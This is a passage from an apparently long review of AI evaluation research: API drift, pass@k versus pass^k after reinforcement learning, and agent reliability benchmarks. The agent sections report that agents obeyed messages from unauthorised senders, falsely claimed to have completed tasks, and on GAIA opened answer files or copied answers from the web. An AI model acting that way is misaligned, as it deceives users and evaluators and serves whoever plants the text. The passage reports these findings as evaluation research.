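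*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for changes in 189 API services by requesting a single token from each one every hour for more than four months and tracking the probabilities the model gave it. The method found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. All but three involved models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to stay the same. The method doesn't show whether a service's answers got better or worse.

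A model's behaviour may change even when its name refers to fixed weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. In June the model used its reasoning mode on 59% of runs, and in a later test on all of them. One of the biases under study halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model began refusing two questions. A single summary score could have missed these changes.

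Some reliability coefficients don't detect a uniform change either. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, uses a form of the ICC that would stay the same if an update lowered every task's score by five points, so the paper reports variation in the total separately.

Comparing a delayed retest with an immediate one helps separate drift from chance variation. Yorke ran the GPT-4.1 judge in May and again in August under a model name that did not fix the version, and 19% of the outcomes changed. In October, with a fixed version, 21% changed between runs on the same day. The judge therefore showed no detectable drift over the three months.

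## How post-training changes the spread of a model's results

Comparing a model before and after one stage of training shows how that stage changed its success probability, p, on each item. Most such comparisons concern reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Researchers agree that this training raises average scores, but they disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, which would raise the ceiling, or only makes it succeed more often on problems it already sometimes solves.

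### Why training needs an occasional success

Many of the models in this dispute learned through GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. Each attempt in a group, often of eight, earns a reward, r, of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

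Each training update makes the token choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Many such updates raise p, the probability that an attempt succeeds.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems, where all eight attempts fail, therefore contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of training. The table shows how often a group of eight contains at least one success and at least one failure.

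| Success probability | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with both outcomes | 0.8% | 7.7% | 57% | 99% | 57% | 7.7% |

A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts almost never affects training. Rare failures are also hard to train away, because a problem that the model solves 99% of the time produces a group with both successes and failures only about one time in 13. But when it does, the lone failure gets an advantage of −2.65, so it has a strong effect.

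Success on one problem can also change p on others, since the same network solves them all, but this effect can be small. In a short run for *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Shan Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems.

### Where the curves cross

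The dispute became prominent in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which reported that trained models solve more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given hundreds. In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 new ones from the same collection.

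| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, most of the drop in pass@256 came after most of the gain in pass@1. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8, which may be chance. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The score on the training problems kept rising over those 300 steps, so the model was increasingly learning those particular problems.

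The paper also shows the distribution of success rates on a set of science and engineering problems. Training pushed the rates towards both ends, so more problems had a rate near 1 or exactly 0, and fewer had a rate of 0.1 or 0.2.

To check for lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems each model had solved. It found at least one valid solution for five of six problems the base model solved, excluding an ambiguous case, and for four of six the trained model solved. Luck therefore explains some of these successes but probably not most, though the samples are tiny.

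Distillation, in which developers train a model on the written-out reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k the team tried. The small model was evidently able to learn better solutions, but they came from the stronger model.

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questioned whether the curves cross. Pass@50 and pass@51 come from the same runs, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing. The paper's test required the trained model to be clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one, with a single margin of error covering the whole curve. Chen Yang tested nine public models, including four that the 2025 paper had used as evidence, at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one passed, and narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing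 several models.

The token limit can determine whether the curves cross. At 8,000 tokens, the base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B ran out of tokens on 31% of runs and DeepScaleR on 12%, and the curves did not cross. At 32,000 tokens, those shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the curves crossed. Chen Yang then tested four models with the larger limit, giving each one 128 runs on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set. The table shows each model's lead over its base.

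| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Clear crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

Crossings happen in only some models, and the losses are much smaller than the gains at one attempt. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses a theoretical model in which problems share solution strategies, and concludes that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. AceReason-7B showed no such loss up to k = 128, so if the theory applies to it, the loss must occur at a larger k.

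### What happens to individual problems

When a model loses two points at large k, p may have risen sharply on some hard problems and fallen on others, rather than falling slightly on all of them. ProRL's base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 runs each. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 runs and the other in none. Chen Yang found that, in all 20 comparisons, problems that were equally hard before training often had very different success rates afterwards.

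The average change was much more regular. Apart from the problems that fell to zero, training multiplied the odds of success by nearly the same factor for easy and hard problems, close to the uniform gain that earlier sections used as a baseline. If the gain were exactly uniform, two problems one unit apart in log odds before training would still be one unit apart afterwards. For the four models, the estimated gap afterwards was between 0.84 and 0.96 units, so harder problems gained slightly more.

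For DeepScaleR, 33 of the 1,060 problems went from at least one success in 128 runs to none, and about 12 went the other way. Chen Yang concludes that these 33 "locked" problems cause the crossing, because removing them eliminates it. That is partly true by definition, since the trained model cannot be behind at k = 128 once every problem that only the base model solved is removed. Chance also accounts for some of the locked problems. The base model had solved about half of the 33 only once, and such problems could easily show no success in a repeat test even if p had not changed.

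Others are real losses. On the locked problems, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the trained models' replies, compared with about a third on similarly hard problems that did not lock. In half the cases, that answer was already the base model's most common mistake. Even when Chen Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it reached the right answer in only 17% of those runs. These problems would show up as an improvement in consistency on a test–retest statistic.

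Chen Yang also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on written solutions, starting both from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model gave an average of 18 different answers per problem over 256 runs. GRPO reduced this to about four and fine-tuning to about nine. On 3,000 new problems, one GRPO version gained 23 points with one attempt per problem, and fine-tuning gained 12. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the four GRPO versions solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, which chance could explain. The fine-tuned model solved 24 more than the base model, which chance would not easily explain. It had again learned from solutions it did not write.

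### Finishing, correctness and reach

Few users run a model hundreds of times, so Shan Yang examined what makes up a gain in single-attempt performance. The study compared 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models their developers started from. Each model attempted every problem eight times under fixed token budgets.

Since an unfinished run counts as wrong, the average score is f × a, where f is the share of runs that finish and a is the share of finished runs that are right. With 0 for the base model and 1 for the trained one, the change splits into two parts:

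finishing = (f₁ − f₀) × a₁

correctness = f₀ × (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its runs and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 76.5%. If we multiply the change in finishing rate by the trained model's accuracy, 25.5 points of the 28.5-point gain come from finishing more runs and 3 from better accuracy. Using the base model's accuracy instead would give 24 and 4.5, so the exact split depends on the convention used.

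Shan Yang calls the correctness part "reliability", meaning accuracy among finished answers rather than agreement between repeated runs.

The third part, reach, measures success on problems that the base model never solved. Let U be the problems on which the base model finished all eight runs and got every one wrong, and let U′ be the same for the trained model. With n problems in total:

reach = (sum of p₁ over U − sum of p₀ over U′) / n

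A model can easily fail all eight runs on a problem it sometimes solves, so some of the trained model's apparent new successes are due to luck. The base model has lucky successes of the same kind on U′, and subtracting them roughly cancels the effect. Finishing and correctness cover the problems outside U, and correctness also includes the amount subtracted from reach, so the three parts add up exactly to the change in the average score.

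At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, differences in how often runs finished accounted for 82% of the change, counting gains and losses by their size. The base models finished 12% to 65% of their physics runs at those budgets, and most of them mainly needed more tokens. On problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, they got 68% right and the base models got 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models got 80% right on the same problems.

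The balance changes when each model gets the budget that its developers used in training. These are the average changes on 300 physics problems.

| Group | Finishing | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 models whose base often ran out of tokens | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 16 models whose base nearly always finished | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |

Correctness rose in all 16 models of the second group, but part of that rise came from how answers were presented. In a sample of 40 problems that a trained model got right more often than its base, 12 of the compared answers differed only in form or in how the grader treated them. For another 26, a language model identified the step that decided the outcome. Each of those steps also appeared in the base model's own attempts, which often contained the right idea but failed to carry it through.

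Reach averaged 0.3 points on physics and never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets. It could have been much higher. On 414 of the 671 problems in a harder physics set, the base model for a model called QuestA finished all eight runs and failed every time. QuestA had the largest reach on that set, at 1.8 points, but solved only ten of those 414 problems in at least half its runs.

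Even these successes mostly disappear when checked. Shan Yang checked 121 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and the base models solved 87 of them with 56 more runs. After further runs and a reading of the answers, only three problems remained where the trained model got the physics right and the base model did not. A second check of 23 problems found two more.

The low reach is more striking because a problem counts as unsolvable for the base model after only eight failed attempts. If the base model's p on a problem is 0.02, it has an 85% chance of failing all eight, so raising p to 0.5 would usually count as new reach. The definition is stricter in another way, because it excludes problems where the base model was never right but sometimes ran out of tokens. Those problems contributed about a tenth of the gain where the base model usually finished and a third where it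 didn't. Counting them would raise the reach of ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL, from about zero to 6.7 points.

A gain in correctness also doesn't necessarily raise the floor, because increasing a low p barely changes pass^4. The split shows that most of the improvement was on problems the base model could already solve, but it doesn't show how dependable the trained model became on them.

### Claims of new ability

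If short training runs only improve existing skills, longer ones might add new skills. The main example is ProRL, whose developers trained it for 2,000 steps across several subjects and reported in 2025 that it could solve problems beyond its base model's limits. Later tests gave mixed results. In Chen Yang's comparison, ProRL did worse than its base model at large k. But ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps, produced two of the five new physics successes that passed Shan Yang's checks. Across 16 models with known training lengths, longer training did not predict more reach.

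Another approach is to change which problems a model practises on. Cai and colleagues ran five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters up to 256 times per problem to find the limit of what each could solve. They fine-tuned each model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 on three mathematics tests averaged 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

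This is good evidence that training can improve a model's best performance, but reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole gain, because the stronger model supplied the missing solutions. Also, two of the three tests were 30-question AIME papers, where one extra solved question adds 3.3 points and 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the correct answer to a given question.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to examine a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it trained. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that training strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as step breaks, arithmetic symbols and the markers around a final answer. Adding those features to the untrained model's activity recovered about 80% of the performance gain.

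Much of the early gain came from putting answers where the grader could find them. In one test, strengthening the features raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly more than training had achieved. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored. Such formatting errors make an item look unsolved or inconsistently solved even though the model can work out the answer.

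Longer training also raised accuracy regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues treat this as a modest gain in reasoning. They also took 29 school mathematics problems that a related model got wrong before training and right after it. When they ran the untrained model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. This is weak evidence about hard problems, because the untrained model got these right on 23.5% of runs.

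### Training for the ceiling or the floor

Standard reinforcement learning optimizes the average score, but a developer could reward pass@k or pass^k instead. Rewarding pass@k gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, while rewarding pass^k gives more weight to those it usually solves. For k = 4, a small rise in p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, adds 4(1 − p)³ times as much to pass@4 as to the average, and 4p³ times as much to pass^4.

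| Current success probability | Weight under pass@4 | Weight under pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 2.9 |

Training on pass@k therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, and several groups have developed methods for it. But Barakat and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, showed that this training can lower pass@1, because updates that help with some problems interfere with others.

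Training on pass^k would instead concentrate on problems the model nearly always solves. A developer could, for example, reward a set of four attempts only if all four were right. None of the methods described here does this. This training would probably need many attempts per problem, because the model rarely fails the problems that get the most weight.

Liu and colleagues' own method, which trains a model on problems it missed once but solved within eight further runs, comes closer to the floor, although its target is accuracy on a single run. They split the resulting change in accuracy on new problems into three parts:

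change = corrected failures that further runs had solved + corrected failures that they had not − new failures on problems solved before

Training on targeted examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a logic test from 50.3% to 62.6%. Training on the same number of examples drawn at random from everything the model had solved raised it to 60.3%. The targeted examples corrected more failures but also caused more new ones, probably because the training no longer covered what the model could already do. A developer who wants to improve a model's worst performance has to track these new failures, because an average score doesn't show them.

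Some training makes a model more consistent without checking any answers. Entropy minimisation, for example, rewards a model for being more certain of its own token choices. Shan Yang cites earlier findings that this alone reproduces much of the gain from reinforcement learning. It can work because a model's most common answer is usually better than its average one. On questions where the most common answer is wrong, the same training would make a model that is occasionally right consistently wrong.

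### Instruction tuning and preference training

Before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became common, developers mainly used instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good replies, and preference training, which rewards replies that people like. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied the effects of both methods and of model size by comparing models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks of graded difficulty, such as addition and anagrams.

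The larger and more heavily trained models were right more often, and their answers depended less on how a question was worded. But they still made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including on easy items. Earlier models often avoided questions they could not answer, while the newer ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers frequently missed. Replacing an evasion with a wrong answer leaves p unchanged, since both score zero, but it makes the failure more harmful.

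Those models are now several generations old. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that recent models get most easy items right every time, though nearly all their failures in that test were still wrong answers rather than refusals or unfinished replies. The test asked for an answer to every question, so it does not show how often models would admit uncertainty if allowed to.

### Small open models and frontier models

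The reinforcement learning studies above used models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly trained on mathematics for a few thousand steps or fewer. At any model size, a group of attempts that all receive the same reward provides no training signal. But a stronger model succeeds occasionally on many more problems, so more of them provide a signal. When it never succeeds on a problem, its developers can add hints, worked solutions or easier versions.

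Model size may matter. In Chen Yang's cleanest comparison, both 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their bases at large k, and neither 7-billion-parameter model clearly did. Shan Yang found more reach in four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters than in any smaller one. But some of that reach was an effect of strict grading. The 32-billion-parameter model's reach on physics fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 when a more flexible judge marked the answers.

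The type of training may matter too. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* suggests that its result might not hold for agents, which can act, see what happens and try again within one run. This feedback gives a model information that neither its base model nor a single final reward contains.

Companies rarely release the same model before and after one stage of training, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on frontier models and can only compare finished releases. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher ceiling than Fable 5.1 on *Humanity's First Exam*, but outsiders cannot tell from the scores whether reinforcement learning, new data or some other change raised it.

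## Whether newer AI agents are more reliable or only more capable

An AI agent works through a task by choosing an action, such as a web search or a change to a database, reading the result, and then choosing the next action. It can fail at any step, and it can cancel a booking or spend someone's money by mistake, so users have more reason to care about its worst performance than they do with a model that only answers questions.

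### Small failure rates over many steps

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each one. If the mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task in 0.99^200, or 13%, of its runs. If the next release halves the risk per step, the success rate rises to 37%. The chance of at least one success in four runs rises from 44% to 84%, but the chance that all four succeed reaches only 2%. An evaluator would see a large improvement in the agent's best performance and almost none in its worst, even though the new release has no new abilities and only makes fewer mistakes.

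Real agents can notice and undo some mistakes, so they are more likely to complete long tasks than this calculation suggests. Failures are also not always independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates gives the wrong success rate for a team. A second such agent checking the first one's work would then catch fewer mistakes than its own failure rate implies.

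### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA tasks, which need web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They scored the models on four dimensions of reliability.

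| Dimension | What it covers | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Five runs of the unchanged task |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | Reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
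| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | GPT-4o read a record of the run and graded any violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents still differed from run to run in whether they succeeded and how much computation they used, and they tended to take the same kinds of action in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

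Calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the actual success rate, improved noticeably in newer agents. On GAIA, however, they were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks could be well calibrated without this ability by saying it is 80% confident after every task, but the user would have no idea which results to check.

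Newer agents also broke fewer rules. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent broke a rule on 33% of tasks and the most accurate on 1%. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The reported rates are probably too low, because GPT-4o judged the violations and language models do this poorly. *Claw-Eval* reports that a model reading full transcripts missed 37 of 96 safety violations that rule-based checks had caught. The downward trend would still hold if GPT-4o missed a similar share of violations for every agent.

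Tool failures did little damage in the Princeton study, but the test was mild. The software made 20% of tool calls fail, then automatically retried each failed call up to three times, with a higher chance of success each time. The agent had to deal with errors on only about 2% of calls. Rewording the instructions did more harm, though how much varied widely between models.

### Consistent failure counts as consistency

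An agent that always fails gets a perfect Princeton consistency score. The table shows three agents from the tracker. The last three columns are calculated from accuracy and outcome consistency, using the formulas in the section on test–retest reliability and a correction for the small number of runs.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks that change between two runs | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
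| 16.7% | 0.80 | 12% | 10% | 23% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 28% | 36% | 64% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 9% | 75% | 85% |

The first and third agents are almost equally consistent, but one solves 10% of tasks twice in a row and the other solves 75%. If reliability means succeeding every time, the more accurate agents are far more reliable. The finding that consistency has barely improved is correct, but it describes only how often results change from one attempt to the next.

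*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows that a consistent agent can be misleading. Four models each attempted 50 coding tasks five times. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run, but on 19 of the tasks all five fixes failed the tests. The wrong fixes for each task resembled one another, which suggests that GPT-5 had misread the problem in the same way each time. All 19 tasks would get a perfect consistency score, and someone who checked only whether the agent finished would see nothing wrong.

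The temperature settings may also hide some progress. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how reliable agents are in normal use. But users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings. Most of the oldest and smallest models are not reasoning models, so they ran with less randomness than many of the newer ones. This could partly explain why consistency improved only slightly and why small models did well.

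### How the overall score depends on its parts

The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always stated 100% confidence would therefore get a score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeded 80.0% of the time and scored 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 if it had stated 80% confidence after every task.

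Because of this link, the overall score is much less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intended, and the two have a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents on the tracker. How their rates of progress compare also depends heavily on the weights given to the parts of the overall score. Between the least accurate agent and the one with the highest overall reliability, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, which closes 70% of the distance to a perfect score. Overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87, which closes 58%. The figure is 36% for consistency alone and 72% for predictability alone, so someone who cared mainly about predictability could use the same data to argue that reliability had kept pace with accuracy.

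The study also uses only two benchmarks, each with one set of agent software. On τ-bench, a different result on a single task moves the score by almost 4 points. The team had to repair the GAIA tests too, after finding that agents could open a file containing the answers or look them up on websites that had copied the benchmark.

Rabanser and colleagues answer two broader objections in an appendix. One is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a capable enough agent would always succeed and so be perfectly consistent. They agree that this is true of an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as models A and B do, and developers can find and work on a fixed set of failures like A's. The tracker gives some support to this reply, since three agents with accuracies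 between 49.9% and 52.8% have outcome consistencies of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73.

The other objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is not much use. The paper reasonably suggests that users change the weights or leave out a dimension, but then no single reliability score can rank agents for everyone.

### Random errors mainly lower the floor

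Harder conditions can show whether an agent's good results depend on everything going smoothly. *Claw-Eval* tests agents on office-style work across several services, with three runs per task. One experiment added random tool faults to 161 tasks, at rates of up to 60%. Of these faults, 70% were error messages and the rest were delays of a few seconds. Pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points, while pass@3 stayed nearly flat. Additional models lost an average of 3.1 points on pass@3 and 9.3 on pass^3.

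One would expect this from random faults. At the highest fault rate, 42% of calls return an error. Suppose a task that an agent used to solve every time needs ten successful calls, and the agent tries each one up to five times. It has a 1.3% chance of running out of tries on each call, and so an 88% chance of completing the task. Because the faults fall on different calls in each run, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is 99.8%, while the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 67%.

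In this example, the agent's skill at the task and its policy for handling errors are unchanged, so a lower pass^3 under random faults doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has become erratic. The agent could do better by retrying more times or finding another route to the same information, and *Claw-Eval* found large differences between models in how much their scores fell.

### Fixed hazards lower the ceiling too

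Lia and Roy Dipta tested agents under conditions that stay the same from run to run. Their benchmark, BackDrop, has 618 tasks in nine simulated apps, including email and payments. Each task has a clean version and versions with hazards, such as the misleading messages and unclear tool errors described earlier. With all the hazards present, the average pass rate across 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%.

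Thirteen of the models ran every task four times. Lia and Roy Dipta draw each model's results as a band from the floor to the ceiling over those four runs, with the ordinary pass rate in between. The band's width is the share of tasks that the model passed in some runs and failed in others. The table shows the strongest and weakest of the 13.

| Model | Conditions | Floor | Pass rate | Ceiling | Width of band |
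|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | clean | 87% | 92.5% | 96.1% | 9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | all hazards | 17% | 29.5% | 44.0% | 27 points |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | clean | 8% | 33.1% | 64.9% | 57 points |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | all hazards | about 1% | 14.2% | 32.5% | 31 points |

Adding hazards lowered the ceiling for all 13 models. For 12 of them, the best of four attempts with hazards was worse than a single attempt without them. The gap between ceiling and floor widened for the five strongest models and narrowed for the other eight. The weaker models' floor was already close to zero, so only their ceiling could fall much further, and the narrower gap is not an improvement. By the Princeton measure of outcome consistency, Qwen3.5 would look more reliable with the hazards than without them.

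Repeated attempts help much less here than in *Claw-Eval* because every run contains the same misleading message. An agent that mistakes it for a legitimate request once will probably do so again, so it almost never solves a task it used to solve almost always. BackDrop's tool error is also less random, since it always occurs on an action the task requires.

The lower ceiling doesn't mean the agents had lost the skills the tasks need. When an agent encountered a message from someone without authority over the task, it did what the message asked and reported success in about half of the runs. Stronger agents encountered these messages more often because they read more of the available records. Gemini 3.8 Flash encountered them in 98% of runs, and the small Qwen3.5 35B-A3B in 50%. Thorough reading usually helps an agent, but it also exposes the agent to more text that could mislead it.

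The test instructions may have made the losses larger than in ordinary use, because they required agents to act on their own and never ask for confirmation. An agent that noticed a conflict could not check with the user. It could still follow the original request or stop and explain why, but few agents stopped. The share of runs in which an agent wrongly claimed to have finished the task or taken some other action also rose, from 27.4% to 61.4%. A user who relied on these reports would not know which results to check.

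### Newer releases on the same tests

The trend in the Princeton study continued with the newest models. All were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

*Claw-Eval* compares three newer models with earlier ones from the same developers, without injected faults.

| Models compared | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap between them |
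|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | 80.8% to 91.3% | 70.8% to 75.2% | 10.0 to 16.1 points |
| GLM 5 Turbo to GLM 5.2 | 73.9% to 83.2% | 57.1% to 65.8% | 16.8 to 17.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8% to 84.3% | 60.2% to 62.9% | 15.6 to 21.4 points |

Pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs, and pass^3, the share solved in all three, both rose in all three comparisons, but pass@3 rose more. Opus 4.8 solved about 17 more tasks at least once than Opus 4.6 did, but only about seven more in all three runs, so it did not yet solve many of the newly solvable tasks reliably. With 161 tasks, the pass^3 gains for Claude and GPT could easily be chance, though Claude's pass@3 gain is harder to explain that way.

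Changing a model's settings can affect its reliability more than moving to a new release. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from low to high reasoning effort increased its pass^3 on these tasks from 32.3% to 55.9%, while GPT-5.4's score varied by no more than 4 points across settings. Anyone comparing releases therefore needs to report the reasoning effort used for each.

Results on CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, are mixed. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the average success rate rose from 65% to 68%, but pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three attempts, slipped from 54% to 53%. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the average rose from 65% to 67% and pass^3 rose from 52% to 58%. Differences this small may not show up again if the test were repeated.

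BackDrop provides the strongest evidence that a newer agent can be more reliable without being more capable under ordinary conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved 90.8% of the clean tasks, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5%. With all the hazards present, Astra solved 72.5% and Sol 29.5%. Astra complied with the unauthorised request in 20% of the runs in which it read the request, compared with 57% for Sol. When the unclear tool error was the only hazard, Astra's pass rate did not fall, while Sol's fell to 79.1%.

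This comparison also supports the Princeton reply that capability does not make reliability redundant, because the model that was more accurate on the clean tasks did worse in less orderly conditions. However, Astra ran each task only once, so its higher pass rate could come from solving more tasks every time or from solving more only occasionally.

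## A study design that can tell the two gains apart

An evaluator would have to run both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol many times on each BackDrop task to find out why Astra's pass rate was higher. A full comparison of an old model with a new one uses the same items for both, with several wordings of each item and many runs of each wording. Before the test begins, the evaluator uses other models to establish how difficult the items are, and people check the answer keys.

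Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, show how to fix difficulty in advance. They repeatedly set aside four of their 21 models for testing and estimated each item's difficulty only from the other 17. If those 17 average m on an item, its difficulty is ln((1 − m)/m), so an average of 90% gives −2.2. They also dropped items on which stronger models did worse. They wanted to rank models using 2% of the items, but a study of worst performance has to keep the easy items that such shortened tests leave out.

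Both models should get the same wordings and run at the settings people normally use. Their runs should alternate so that any change in the service affects both. The evaluator should sort the results for each wording separately before combining them. Otherwise, an item that a model always solves in one wording and never in another would look like one it fails at random.

### A table of moves

This invented example has 200 items and, for simplicity, one wording of each. "Never" means a success probability of 0, "always" means 1, and "sometimes" means anything in between.

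| Old model | New: never | New: sometimes | New: always | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28 | 9 | 3 | 40 |
| Sometimes | 2 | 29 | 29 | 60 |
| Always | 0 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Total | 30 | 42 | 128 | 200 |

Twelve items left the "never" group and two entered it, so the ceiling rose by 10 items, or 5 points. Thirty-two items entered the "always" group and four left it, so the floor rose by 28 items, or 14 points. Three items went straight from "never" to "always" and count towards both gains.

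*The Invisible Leash* (2025) uses a smaller version of this table that sorts questions only by whether both models, one or neither ever solved them. The smaller table would show the ceiling gain here, but not the 29 items that went from "sometimes" to "always".

### What five runs would show

The evaluator cannot see these probabilities, only the results of a limited number of runs. Suppose each model gets five runs per item, and the probabilities of its "sometimes" items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every count from zero to five successes is then equally likely, so a sixth of these items look like "never" and another sixth look like "always". On average, the evaluator would see this:

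| Old model | New: 0 of 5 | New: 1 to 4 of 5 | New: 5 of 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 31 | 9 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 to 4 of 5 | 4 | 13 | 23 | 40 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 | 6 | 102 | 110 |
| Total | 37 | 28 | 135 | 200 |

Ten items now appear to move from "never" to "always", although only three did. The ceiling gain appears to be 13 items instead of 10, and the floor gain 25 instead of 28. If the evaluator tested the old model twice, about five items would leave "never" and about five would enter "always" by chance. About as many would move the other way, so only the net change is evidence of a gain. With 20 runs, the share of "sometimes" items misclassified in each direction falls from one in six to one in 21.

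We can use the counts in the middle to correct the totals. The old model has 10 items at each count from one to four successes. If the pattern continues, about 10 of its 50 items with no successes and 10 of its 110 items with five are really "sometimes" items. That leaves 40 and 100, the true totals.

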